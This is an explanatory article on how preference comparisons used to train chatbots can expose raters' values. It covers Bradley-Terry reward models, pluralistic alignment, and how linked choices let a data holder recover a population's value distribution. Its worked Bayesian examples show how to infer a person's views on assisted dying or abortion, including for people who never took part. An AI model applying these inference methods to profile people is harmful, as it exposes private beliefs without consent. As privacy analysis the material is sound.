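# Privacy risks of inferring a population's values from preference feedback

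## How comparisons become a picture of what people value

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments of their answers, to steer them toward answers that people like. Each judgment is usually a comparison, in which a rater reads a prompt and two possible answers and picks the better one. Raters may be paid annotators, survey participants or ordinary users. Someone who sees enough of their choices may be able to work out what a particular rater believes, or who the rater is. They may also learn things about a town or a religious community that its members never chose to publish. These risks matter more now that developers want to know how values vary across a population, and not just what the average rater prefers.

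### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a rater compares two answers to a prompt about whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die. Answer A rests mainly on the patient's right to choose, and answer B on the duty to protect life. The rater picks A, and the developer stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, perhaps with a code that identifies the rater.

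The next step is to build a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score for how much raters would like that answer. Raters never supply scores themselves, so the developer has to infer them from choices. The standard tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

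With a score of 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result, while a gap of 3 would give 95%. Training starts with poor scores and improves them by adjusting the reward model to reduce a total penalty. The penalty for each stored comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B. Because one neural network produces all the scores, it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

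Real raters may not behave as the Bradley-Terry formula assumes. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in that case, fitting it produces the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the choice frequencies in the data.

The last step is to train the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this method at OpenAI to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons,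 all from one person, so even a short working session leaves a sizeable record. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, still present this basic pipeline as the standard one.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Instead of a score, it uses how much the probability of an answer has changed from the starting model.

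Feedback comes from users as well as paid annotators. Anyone who chooses between two candidate replies in a chat window is acting as a rater. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explained in May 2025 that an April update to ChatGPT had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an additional reward signal. The company also looked at users' side-by-side preferences when it tested new models.

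### What a single score leaves out

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. If 70% of raters always choose answer A on assisted dying and 30% always choose B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85. The gap is the same if every rater is torn and picks A seven times out of ten, so the reward model is identical whether or not the population is split into two firm camps.

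Training the language model can then make the minority's preference almost disappear from its answers. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, where training reaches its exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(β × gap), where β is a setting for how hard training pushes toward high scores. With β at 5 and the raters split 70 to 30, a model that began with even odds would end up giving answer A about 69 times for every B.

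Fitting a single score to more than two answers amounts to holding an election. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a sufficiently flexible reward model with unlimited data ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means how often an answer beats a randomly chosen rival. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, treat preference training as implicit voting in this sense. Such a vote gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users find the information a slight nuisance, a loss of 1 point each, and the other 20% gain 10 points each. Including it produces an average gain of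 1.2 points per user, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

How much of this matters in practice depends on how much raters disagree. The InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and trained, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

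### Why developers want the whole distribution

The alternative to an average is a description of which preferences people hold and how many people hold each. A rater type is a group of raters who would choose each answer with the same probabilities. The value distribution is the share of the population that belongs to each type. In the assisted-dying example, the population with two camps has two types, with shares of 70% and 30%, and the torn population has just one. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer version in which a type is a list of numbers, one for each feature an answer might have, and the value distribution is spread over all possible lists.

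One reason to want this picture is to represent minorities properly. Work with this aim is called pluralistic alignment, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works in and around the field. Some methods try to cover the range of views people hold, some try to follow a perspective the user specifies, and some try to reproduce the shares, so that a view with 20% support appears in about 20% of answers. Wu and Bodhwani also show why matching the overall shares is not enough. If one group chooses an option 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, a model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall figure of 50%. To catch the error, a developer needs data on each group, which requires knowing more about the raters.

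Personalization is a separate aim that requires even more detail. The pipeline in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) begins by fitting a small set of shared scoring functions and a set of weights for each rater. One rater's weights might be 0.7 on one function and 0.3 on another. The output therefore includes a compact numerical summary of each person's preferences, even if nobody intended to profile them.

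Developers also want to tell real disagreement from noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a reward model that produces a spread of scores for each answer. They trained it on a mix of comparisons, some by raters judging helpfulness and others by raters judging harmlessness, without labeling which was which. In one version of the method, the answers explained a 0.53 share of the variation in scores on the mixture, compared with 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. This drop revealed the conflict between the two groups of comparisons. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of a set of prompts built to trick chatbots. A model that scored answers by the low end of their spread did so on 13%, but was two percentage points less accurate in judging helpfulness.

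The distribution is still not the right target for every question. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half the public believes some misconception, nobody wants a model that asserts it half the time. On factual matters, developers should often average out disagreement. But unlinked choices do not show which kind of disagreement is present. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split could come from two lasting camps, from people who each choose at random, or from people who had no preference but had to click on something.

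According to Ge and colleagues, developers typically collect preference data without keeping rater identifiers, which is enough to estimate an average. Recovering the whole distribution of values adds a privacy risk because it requires linked comparisons, meaning several that the data holder knows came from the same rater, even if the rater's name is unknown. Under Ge and colleagues' assumptions, two per person suffice. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on rater identities as common among existing approaches and presents a method that learns the main directions in which preferences vary without knowing who made which choice. The method was tested on simulated control tasks, not on chatbots.

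### Why a choice can be sensitive when the text is public

The assisted-dying prompt and its two answers contain nothing secret, and a language model may have written both answers. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) start from the premise that the prompt and answers usually come from already public material, while the choice between them expresses a personal preference that needs protection. In their setting, the sensitive part of the record is the single bit that shows which answer the person chose.

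A choice between two answers can reveal a good deal about the rater. A rater who prefers an answer on assisted dying that is based on the patient's right to choose has given a hint about their view of the practice, and probably a fainter one about their religion. Choices between two answers on abortion, or two summaries of a party's record on immigration, can be similarly revealing. One choice is weak evidence, since the rater may simply have liked the better-written answer, but a series of choices that all lean the same way is harder to explain by style. These topics also come up outside political surveys. Ouyang and colleagues note that the inputs their contractors handled for a general-purpose assistant could include controversial and sensitive subjects.

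The assumption that prompts are public suits annotators who work through a list someone else prepared. It suits chatbot users less well, because when they pick between two replies, they have usually written the prompt themselves, and it may reveal more than their choice does.

### Who is looking, and what they could learn

The collector, meaning the company or research group that gathers the comparisons, sees the most. It normally holds every raw choice, linked to an account or a payroll record. OpenAI recruited the InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and ScaleAI, tested them and answered their questions in a shared chat room, so they were hardly anonymous to the company. Even a collector that deletes these links before training has had access to them. Chowdhury and colleagues study an exception, in which software on the rater's side randomizes each choice before sending it, so the collector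 never receives the true one.

Publishers vary a lot in what they leave in a released dataset. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares several public collections. HelpSteer2 contains combined scores for each answer and no rater identities. PRISM has one participant per conversation, so all the judgments within a conversation come from the same person. Few datasets include separate labels from several people for the same item, according to the paper. Researchers who study disagreement need these datasets most.

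Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, doesn't have the comparisons themselves, but can run the model on any text and inspect the exact results. With a reward model, they can get the precise score of any answer. With direct preference optimization, someone who has both the trained model and the starting model can compare the probabilities that the two assign to any two answers to a prompt, and calculate the difference between the answers' implied scores. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone could have this access.

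Most people can only query a model by typing a prompt and reading the reply, though some services also return word probabilities. They see any one rater's choices only indirectly, through a model trained on everyone's choices together. They can still ask as many questions as the service allows, and they may also have a released dataset. The dataset and the model's replies are more informative together than either is alone.

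These observers might make four kinds of inference, which can be illustrated with a nurse in a small town who was paid to compare a few dozen answers. Attribute inference means deducing something she did not disclose, such as her view of assisted dying, from her choices on other questions. Re-identification means connecting an unnamed record to her. It need not reveal any new opinion, but it turns everything in the record into a fact about a known person. Membership inference means deducing whether her comparisons helped to train a given model, which can be damaging by itself if, say, all the raters were patients of one clinic. Group inference means learning how nurses, or people in her town, tend to answer. It requires no record of her, and it can have consequences for neighbours who never rated anything. Differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one person's data can affect a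 result, is not designed to rule out group inference, because that is very close to what the developer set out to learn.

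## What a few comparisons per person reveal about a population

Most raters make only a few comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots, had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset. That is an average of fewer than three votes each, as Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* So few votes reveal little about one visitor's values, but they may still reveal how values vary across all 90,000 users, depending mainly on whether each person's votes are linked.

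Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would be consistent with only one value of the quantity. If two different populations would produce exactly the same data, collecting more of it cannot tell them apart.

### One unlinked choice per rater

If each rater chooses once between answers A and B on assisted dying, and the collector doesn't record which rater made which choice, the data reduce to one number, the share of raters who chose A. Pukdee and colleagues treat such shares, one for each pair of answers, as the basic information that comparison data contain, whatever process produced the choices.

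Saravanan and colleagues worked out what that share does not determine. In their model, a rater may prefer A, prefer B or have no preference, which count as +1, −1 and 0. A rater who has no preference but must choose picks A or B with equal probability. Three numbers describe the population's view of the question: the average score (μ), the share of responses that express no preference (α) and lasting disagreement (τ). Lasting disagreement is the variance across raters of each person's average score, so it measures how much people differ after averaging out the variation in each person's responses.

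The three explanations of an even split mentioned earlier differ in τ and α but not in μ:

| Population | μ | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks A half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The share of choices that go to A equals (1 + μ)/2, so the data determine μ exactly. But α and τ can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For the 70 to 30 split discussed earlier, μ is 0.4, τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84, and up to 60% of people could have no preference. If two populations have the same μ, any test that uses these data to tell them apart will be wrong at least half the time about one of them.

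The fair-coin assumption is optimistic. If people without a preference tend to click the answer on the left, for example, the data no longer determine even μ.

Adding more answers to compare does not solve the problem in general. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) constructs a population with a minority that cares a great deal about one special answer. Suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with scores equal to five times their utilities. About 20% of people value the special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining 80% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The special answer is then worth 0.20 to the average person and each of the others only 0.08, but every pair of answers splits evenly, so nobody could tell from the comparisons which answer is special.

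In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if a population contains at least two types of rater, no method can reliably learn from unlinked comparisons how answers rank by average utility. They also proved that a family of estimators, including most practical learning methods, cannot recover how much utilities vary from person to person.

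There is an exception when the population's structure is known in advance. Suppose it consists of exactly two rater types, each of which follows the Bradley-Terry formula. With n answers, each type has n − 1 unknown scores, since only the gaps between scores matter. One type's share of the population is also unknown, which makes 2n − 1 unknowns in total. The data supply one win rate for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four answers give six win rates for seven unknowns, which is too few, but five answers give ten win rates for nine unknowns. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that with five or more answers, unlinked comparisons determine both types and their shares in almost every case.

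Exceptions exist, but they are so rare that a randomly drawn population would almost never be one. The hidden minority is one exception, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites another explicit counterexample, published by Zhao and Xia in 2019. The proof also assumes the exact win rates are known, so it doesn't show how many raters would be needed in practice. It offers no guarantee for a real population with an unknown number of types.

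Even without links, a data holder can calculate limits on the size of a camp. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a camp as everyone who has the same favorite answer, and assumes that each rater always follows a fixed ranking. Suppose answer A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 70%, while B beats C in 55%. Everyone in A's camp would choose A over B, so that camp cannot exceed 60% of raters. Similarly, each camp can be no larger than its answer's lowest win rate, which caps A's camp at 60%, B's at 40% and C's at 30%. Because the three camps add up to 100%, A's must contain at least 30% of raters.

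These caps become loose when there are many answers. Kim and colleagues tried them on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens recommendation site. The caps averaged 19%, which they consider meaningfully tight, though the 20 camps average only 5% of people each. A cap is most informative when an answer loses heavily to a rival. If a rival beats an answer 95 to 5, that answer is the favorite of at most 5% of people, and the data holder can work this out without any rater codes.

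### Two linked choices

Suppose each rater faces the same question twice, and the two choices are linked. A rater's choices always match in a population of two firm camps, but match only half the time among people who waver. The covariance between the two choices captures this extra information. It is the average product of the two scores minus the square of the average score, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that it equals τ. With two equal camps, the product is always 1 and the average score is 0, so the covariance is 1. Among waverers, the average product and the average score are both 0, so the covariance is 0.

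Equivalently, τ/2 is the rate at which two different raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater disagrees with their own earlier choice. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. To find out how much of the other 27% came from lasting differences in values, one would also need to know how often each contractor would have repeated their own choice.

Repeating a question does not distinguish people who waver from people who have no preference, since both answer at random when they have to choose. Telling them apart requires an option to abstain, and α is the share of responses that use it. Estimating τ still requires linked repeats. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a simple rule for deciding, for each question, whether a developer should average out the disagreement, personalize the answer or ask again. With unlinked forced choices alone, the rule did little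 better than chance. With up to 64 linked repeats and 64 responses that allowed abstention, on top of 512 ordinary choices, it reliably selected the right action.

A formal guarantee takes much more data. For one question, with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1 from the cutoffs between actions, the formulas require about 960 responses if people can abstain, 15,300 pairs of repeated responses, or 61,300 ordinary choices. Allowing abstention takes less data because the data holder can count abstentions directly, whereas lasting disagreement has to be calculated as the difference between two estimates.

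All this relies on each rater's two choices being independent, apart from that rater's underlying leaning. Someone who remembers their first choice and repeats it to be consistent would look like someone with firm convictions. Shirali and colleagues do not need to ask anyone the same question twice, because they train a model to jointly predict pairs of choices by the same person, which may concern different prompts. They use that model to estimate the variance in utilities, which cannot be estimated from unlinked data. They rightly describe this as minimal information about raters, since the method requires only the fact that one person made both choices, not that person's name, age or politics.

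### What each further choice adds

Two choices per rater show that people differ, but often not how. In one hypothetical population, a third of raters never pick A and the rest pick it with probability 0.75. In another, a third always pick A and the rest pick it with probability 0.25. If each rater chooses twice, both populations produce the same results: 37.5% pick A twice, 25% pick it once and 37.5% never pick it. Adding more raters would not distinguish the two populations, but a third choice per rater would, because 28.1% of raters in the first population would pick A all three times, compared with 34.4% in the second.

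The general rule concerns the moments of p, the probability that a given rater picks A. The kth moment is the average of pᵏ over the population, so the first is the average of p and the second is the average of p². A rater picks A k times in a row with probability pᵏ, so the kth moment is also the share of raters who would pick A every time in k choices. The two populations in the example have the same first and second moments, 0.5 and 0.375, but different third moments.

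Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) proved in *Learning Populations of Parameters* that t choices per rater determine exactly the first t moments of the distribution of p, the probability that a rater picks A. The chance that a rater picks A in k of t choices is a constant times p^k(1 − p)^(t−k), which is a polynomial of degree t in p. Its average over the population is therefore a combination of the first t moments, so any two populations that share those moments produce the same distribution of data.

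Their estimator has two steps. The first estimates the moments from each rater's count of A choices. If a rater picked A in X of t choices, their contribution to the kth moment is the fraction of all groups of k choices that are all A. Someone who picked A twice out of three times contributes 2/3 to the first moment, 1/3 to the second (one of the three possible pairs is all A), and 0 to the third. The average of these contributions over all raters is an unbiased estimate of each moment.

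The second step turns the estimated moments into a distribution. The estimator divides the range of possible probabilities, 0 to 1, into a fine grid and finds the share of the population at each point that best reproduces those moments. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Its size doesn't depend on the number of raters, and an ordinary computer can solve it quickly.

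The obvious alternative is to calculate each rater's share of A choices and draw a histogram. With three choices per rater, each share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, even if nobody's true probability of choosing A is any of those values. Tian and colleagues measure error by the earth mover's distance, the average amount by which raters' probabilities would have to shift to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. If each rater makes t choices, the histogram's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, however many raters take part. With enough raters, the moment method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Quadrupling the number of choices per rater would therefore halve the histogram's error and cut the moment method's error to a quarter.

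No method can improve on the 1/t rate. For every t, there are two populations with the same first t moments that lie at least 1/(2t) apart. Their data are identical, so an estimator has to give the same result for both, and its average error on one of them must be at least half the distance between them. The worst-case error is therefore at least 1/(4t). The two populations with opposite hard cores are such a pair for t = 2, and they are 1/3 apart.

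For very short records, the upper guarantee is much weaker than the rate suggests. It is the sum of π/t, where t is the number of choices per rater, and a sampling error that grows roughly as 3^t divided by the square root of the number of raters. At t = 3, the first term alone exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so the guarantee is uninformative. Each additional choice per rater also requires roughly nine times as many raters to keep the sampling error from growing.

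Tests on real data are more encouraging. Tian and colleagues took 25,156 airline flights, each with at least 50 records of whether it left late, and gave their method only six or ten records per flight. It closely reproduced the distribution of delay probabilities from the full records. They also used it to test whether some litters of puppies lean toward males, using about 8,000 litters. The first two moments were about 0.497 and 0.249, very close to the 0.5 and 0.25 expected if every puppy had an even chance of being male, so the method can also show that a population has no hidden types.

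In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the psychologist F. M. Lord, who in the 1960s wanted to know how ability varied among people who had each taken a short test. They show that maximum likelihood, a more familiar method than matching moments, also reaches the 1/t rate. It picks the distribution under which the observed counts are most probable. The rate holds while the number of choices per rater is small, at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of raters. With more choices per rater, matching all the moments fails because the high ones are too noisy, while maximum likelihood keeps improving, but more slowly.

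### A minority of 10%

Suppose 90% of raters pick a certain answer, A, with probability 0.2, and the other 10% pick it with probability 0.9. The data holder doesn't know this. Each of 10,000 raters chooses three times, and the choices are linked. On average, the counts would be:

| Times a rater picked A | Raters | From the 90% | From the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 | 4,608 | 1 |
| 1 | 3,483 | 3,456 | 27 |
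| 2 | 1,107 | 864 | 243 |
| 3 | 801 | 72 | 729 |

The data holder sees only the second column. The first moment is the overall share of choices that went to A:

(3,483 × 1 + 1,107 × 2 + 801 × 3) / 30,000 = 0.27

For the second moment, raters with two A choices contribute 1/3 each and raters with three contribute 1:

(1,107 × 1/3 + 801) / 10,000 = 0.117

Only raters who picked A every time contribute to the third moment, which is 801 / 10,000 = 0.0801.

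Now assume that there are two rater types, with unknown probabilities p and q. Let s be their sum and r their product. Both p and q solve the equation x² = sx − r. Because the equation holds for every rater, it also holds on average, which gives one relation between the first two moments. Multiplying it by x before averaging gives another:

0.117 = 0.27s − r

0.0801 = 0.117s − 0.27r

The solution is s = 1.1 and r = 0.18, so the equation x² − 1.1x + 0.18 = 0 has roots 0.2 and 0.9. If w is the share of raters at 0.9, then 0.2(1 − w) + 0.9w must equal the average of 0.27, so w is 10%. Three choices per person are therefore enough to recover both types and the size of the minority exactly.

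Three choices per rater are too few to measure any individual well. Of the 801 raters who picked A every time, 72 belong to the majority. A histogram of each rater's share of A choices would put 46% of raters at 0 and 8% at 1, although no rater's true probability of picking A is 0 or 1, and its earth mover's distance from the true distribution would be about 0.19. The population estimate is accurate because individual luck averages out across thousands of raters. A separate inference can then use the recovered shares to improve a guess about a particular rater.

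Real counts would vary around these averages. With 10,000 raters, the estimated size of the minority would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points, and its estimated probability of picking A by about 0.02. With 100 raters, those errors would be about ten times as large, and an estimate of 10% give or take 7 points is of little use. Any noise a developer adds to protect raters would make the moments less accurate still.

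The solution also depends on assuming that there are two types of rater. Consider a population in which 9.6% of raters never pick A, 83.6% pick it with probability 0.241 and 6.8% always pick it. Its first three moments are also 0.27, 0.117 and 0.0801, so it would produce the same table, apart from rounding. Both populations contain a small group that strongly favors A, and that conclusion looks fairly secure. But whether the group makes up 10% or 7% of raters, and whether its members always pick A, depends on an assumption that three choices per rater cannot test. A fourth choice could help distinguish the populations, because 5.2% of raters in the two-type population would pick A exactly three times out of four, compared with 3.6% in the other.

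Developers seldom ask one person the same question three times, but the method also works across questions. Tian and colleagues extended it to raters who each have a separate probability for each question. The relevant moments then include averages of products, such as the probability of picking A on assisted dying times the probability of picking A on abortion. A data holder needs only one choice per question from each rater to estimate that average. Suppose both questions split evenly. If the two views are unrelated, about 25% of raters will pick A on both. If 45% do, the views are closely related. Data that didn't link each rater's answers would show two even splits in either case.

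### When a developer wants only a ranking

A developer may only want to know which of several chatbots has the highest average utility, rather than the whole distribution. Gölz and colleagues had shown that one comparison per person isn't enough even for that, so Aiyer and Shao asked how many times the same person must compare the same two chatbots on the same task.

Their answer also comes down to moments. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person who picks A with probability p has a utility gap between A and B proportional to log(p/(1 − p)). This can be written as an infinite sum:

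log(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + ...

In the kth term, p^k is the chance that A wins k comparisons in a row, and (1 − p)^k is the chance that B does. With d repeated comparisons, a data holder can estimate the first d terms directly and average them over people. The sum of the missing terms shrinks exponentially as d grows. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and serve directly as Bradley-Terry scores, this sum is at most about 0.02 after ten repeats and 0.0005 after twenty. It shrinks more slowly if people choose more consistently.

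As a result, the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to resolve. Aiyer and Shao construct two populations with the same first d moments and opposite rankings, so no method can do fundamentally better. The straightforward approach, which estimates each person's utilities within the allowed range and then averages them, needs on the order of 1/Δ² repeats. When the gap is ten times smaller, it needs a hundred times as many repeats, whereas the better methods need only a fixed number more.

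They also describe a method that draws the number of repeats for each person at random, usually a small one. In their simulations, it used between 1 and 2.24 comparisons on average, although a few people had to answer many more times. Chatbot Arena's votes fall short of this design, since its users cast fewer than three votes each across all their prompts. So even a developer who only wants a fair average, rather than a map of camps, has a reason to collect linked comparisons.

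### Choosing among three answers

Letting raters choose among three answers provides some of the same information from a single click. Suppose A, B and C are equally popular on average, and raters split evenly between any two of them. If people's feelings about the three are unrelated, each will win about a third of three-way choices. But if each person likes A and B equally, C will win half the time, and A and B will split the other half.

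*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people's utilities for different answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in several dimensions. The paper proves that with at least three answers, infinitely many such distributions fit any set of pairwise results, so pairwise choices cannot reveal which answers appeal to the same people. Best-of-three choices determine all the averages and correlations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and scale. Because the distribution has a single peak, the model can describe a population that varies around a center but not one divided into separate camps.

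According to An and Du, Chidambaram and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their work on direct preference optimization. They argue that choices between two answers can be insufficient when the population contains hidden groups, and that raters should give richer, three-way feedback.

A three-way choice links two comparisons by the same person, even if each rater makes only one choice. Someone who picks C from answers A, B and C reveals that they prefer C to A and C to B. Both comparisons are in one record, so deleting rater codes won't separate them. The same is true of the rankings of up to nine answers that InstructGPT's contractors produced.

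A collector can limit what raters disclose by choosing questions carefully. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) studies which facts about a person's ranking a set of choices can reveal without revealing anything else, and cites the European Union's rule that organizations should collect no more personal data than they need. For example, a collector can learn which products someone finds acceptable by offering each one against the option of taking nothing, which does not reveal how the person ranks the acceptable products. But with three or more products, no set of choices reveals someone's two best acceptable products and nothing else. These results concern one person whose choices are always consistent, so they do not carry over directly to noisy data from many people.

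### Why the link matters

The theorems in these papers together suggest that knowing which choices came from the same rater makes a value distribution recoverable, though none of the papers states this as a general principle. If a million raters each answer one question, their answers reveal only an average. Each extra choice per rater, if linked to that rater's other choices, reveals one more moment of the distribution.

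Strong assumptions can reduce the need to link comparisons from the same person. Zhang and colleagues need no links if there are exactly two Bradley-Terry types. Ge and colleagues need only two linked comparisons per rater, but they assume that a person's values take the form of weights on the features of an answer. Without such assumptions, a developer needs longer linked records.

For a single question, the collector doesn't have to keep the link for long. Vinayak and colleagues point out that the estimate depends only on how many people gave each possible number of A choices. In the example with 10,000 raters, those are the four counts in the table. A collector could tally them, delete the rater codes and still recover the minority of 10%. Deleting the codes protects raters less when there are many questions. Ten questions with two answers each allow 1,024 different patterns of choices.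 With 1,000 raters, many of those patterns would belong to just one person, so a table of counts would amount to a list of individual records.

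## Inferring one person's values from the population's

Someone who knows a population's value distribution can use it to estimate one person's values. In the example with 10,000 raters, 10% belong to a minority that picks answer A with probability 0.9, and everyone else picks it with probability 0.2. Before seeing any of a rater's choices, a data holder should estimate a 10% chance that she belongs to the minority. Each choice then raises or lowers that estimate.

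### Updating on a rater's choices

Bayes' rule combines how common each type is with how likely its members are to make the choices in question:

P(minority | choices) = 0.1 × P(choices | minority) / [0.1 × P(choices | minority) + 0.9 × P(choices | majority)]

If the rater picks A once, the rule puts her chance of being in the minority at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. A second A raises this to 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.036), or 69%, and a third to 0.0729 / (0.0729 + 0.0072), or 91%. Choosing B is stronger evidence in the other direction, because each B divides the odds that she is in the minority by 0.8/0.1, or 8, while each A multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If she picks A twice and B once, her chance of being in the minority is 22%.

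Knowing her type also helps the data holder guess her views on subjects she was never asked about, which is called attribute inference. Suppose the three choices concerned assisted dying, and 80% of the minority but only 30% of the majority would pick a particular answer to a question about abortion. The data holder would put her chance of picking that answer at 35% before seeing any of her choices, and at about 76% after seeing three A choices.

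### People who never contributed data

The same calculation works for people outside the dataset. Suppose the nurse who compared answers for pay has a neighbour who refused to take part. The neighbour later uses a chatbot that sometimes shows her two replies, and three times she picks the one the minority prefers. If she comes from the same population, the chance that she belongs to the minority is again 91%. The developer needs only her three choices and three numbers learned from other people: 10%, 0.9 and 0.2. With 10,000 raters in the dataset, her refusal to join would hardly have changed those numbers.

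The starting figure has to suit the person, though. If only 1% of people in her town belonged to the minority, three A choices would raise the chance that she did to just 48%. A data holder who started from the national figure of 10% would be far too confident that she belonged to the minority.

An outsider may not need the developer's model either. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) studies attacks that infer a missing attribute, such as marital status, from a model trained on census or hospital records. It cites earlier work by Jayaraman and colleagues, who found that such attacks usually did worse than a simpler method, which learns how the attributes correlate in a separate sample about a tenth the size of the training data and uses this to fill in the missing one. The simpler method becomes much less reliable when the sample comes from a different population,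 for the same reason that the national figure misleads in the neighbour's town.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

Even when every assumption holds, 9% of the people flagged after three A choices belong to the majority. In a population of a million, flagging everyone with three A choices would pick out about 80,100 people, 7,200 of them wrongly. It would also miss 27% of the minority, because each member has only a 73% chance of picking A three times in a row.

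The calculation also assumes that the three choices are independent once the rater's type is fixed. If the questions are nearly identical, or she repeats her first choice to be consistent, the second and third choices may add no information. The correct probability would then be 33%, but the data holder would still calculate 91%. Similarly, a rater who always picks the longer reply could be mistaken for a committed member of whichever camp has the longer answers.

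The types themselves may be wrong, because the counts from the 10,000 raters fit the three-type population equally well. In that population, 6.8% of raters always pick A, and someone who has picked A three times has an 85% chance of being one of them. The two models give her similar chances of picking A again, 84% and 89%. They differ more in the type they assign her, so a prediction of her next choice is more reliable than a label such as "member of the 10% minority."

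### How many comparisons reveal an individual's preferences

With many possible answers to compare, a data holder has to learn the types and assign people to them at the same time. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that this is possible when users fall into a few types and each type follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Grouping people is difficult because two people have rarely judged the same pairs. Twenty answers make 190 pairs, so two people who each judge ten random pairs will more often than not have none in common.

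Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting each user's net wins for each answer, the number of times the user chose it minus the number of times they rejected it. Someone who prefers A to B, A to C and C to B has net wins of 2 for A, 0 for C and −2 for B. This replaces 190 mostly empty entries with 20 much less noisy ones. Their algorithm groups users with similar net wins, then fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to each group. They proved that the fitted scores remain close to the true ones even if the algorithm puts a few users in the wrong group.

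With r types, n users and m answers, the method needs on the order of r × max(m, n) × log m × log² n comparisons per type. When there are about as many answers as users, Wu and colleagues estimate that each user must supply roughly r² comparisons, times logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of types quadruples the comparisons needed from each user. The guarantee allows up to 1/log n of each type's users to be assigned to the wrong type, which is about 11% for 10,000 users.

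This theorem shows how the number of comparisons needed from each user grows, but it does not give a practical estimate of that number. Its condition includes a constant of 512 and, taken literally, would require about 800,000 comparisons from each user with two types, 10,000 users and 10,000 answers. The theorem also assumes that all types are the same size, so it does not cover a minority of 10%.

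People may differ in how they weigh the same features rather than fall into types. *Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) makes this assumption, with r features shared by all users. A table of scores with a row for each user and a column for each answer then has low rank, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows. A data holder can therefore fill in the missing parts of one person's row using everyone else's. Park, Zhang and colleagues describe the data on any single user as "woefully insufficient to infer anything for that user in isolation."

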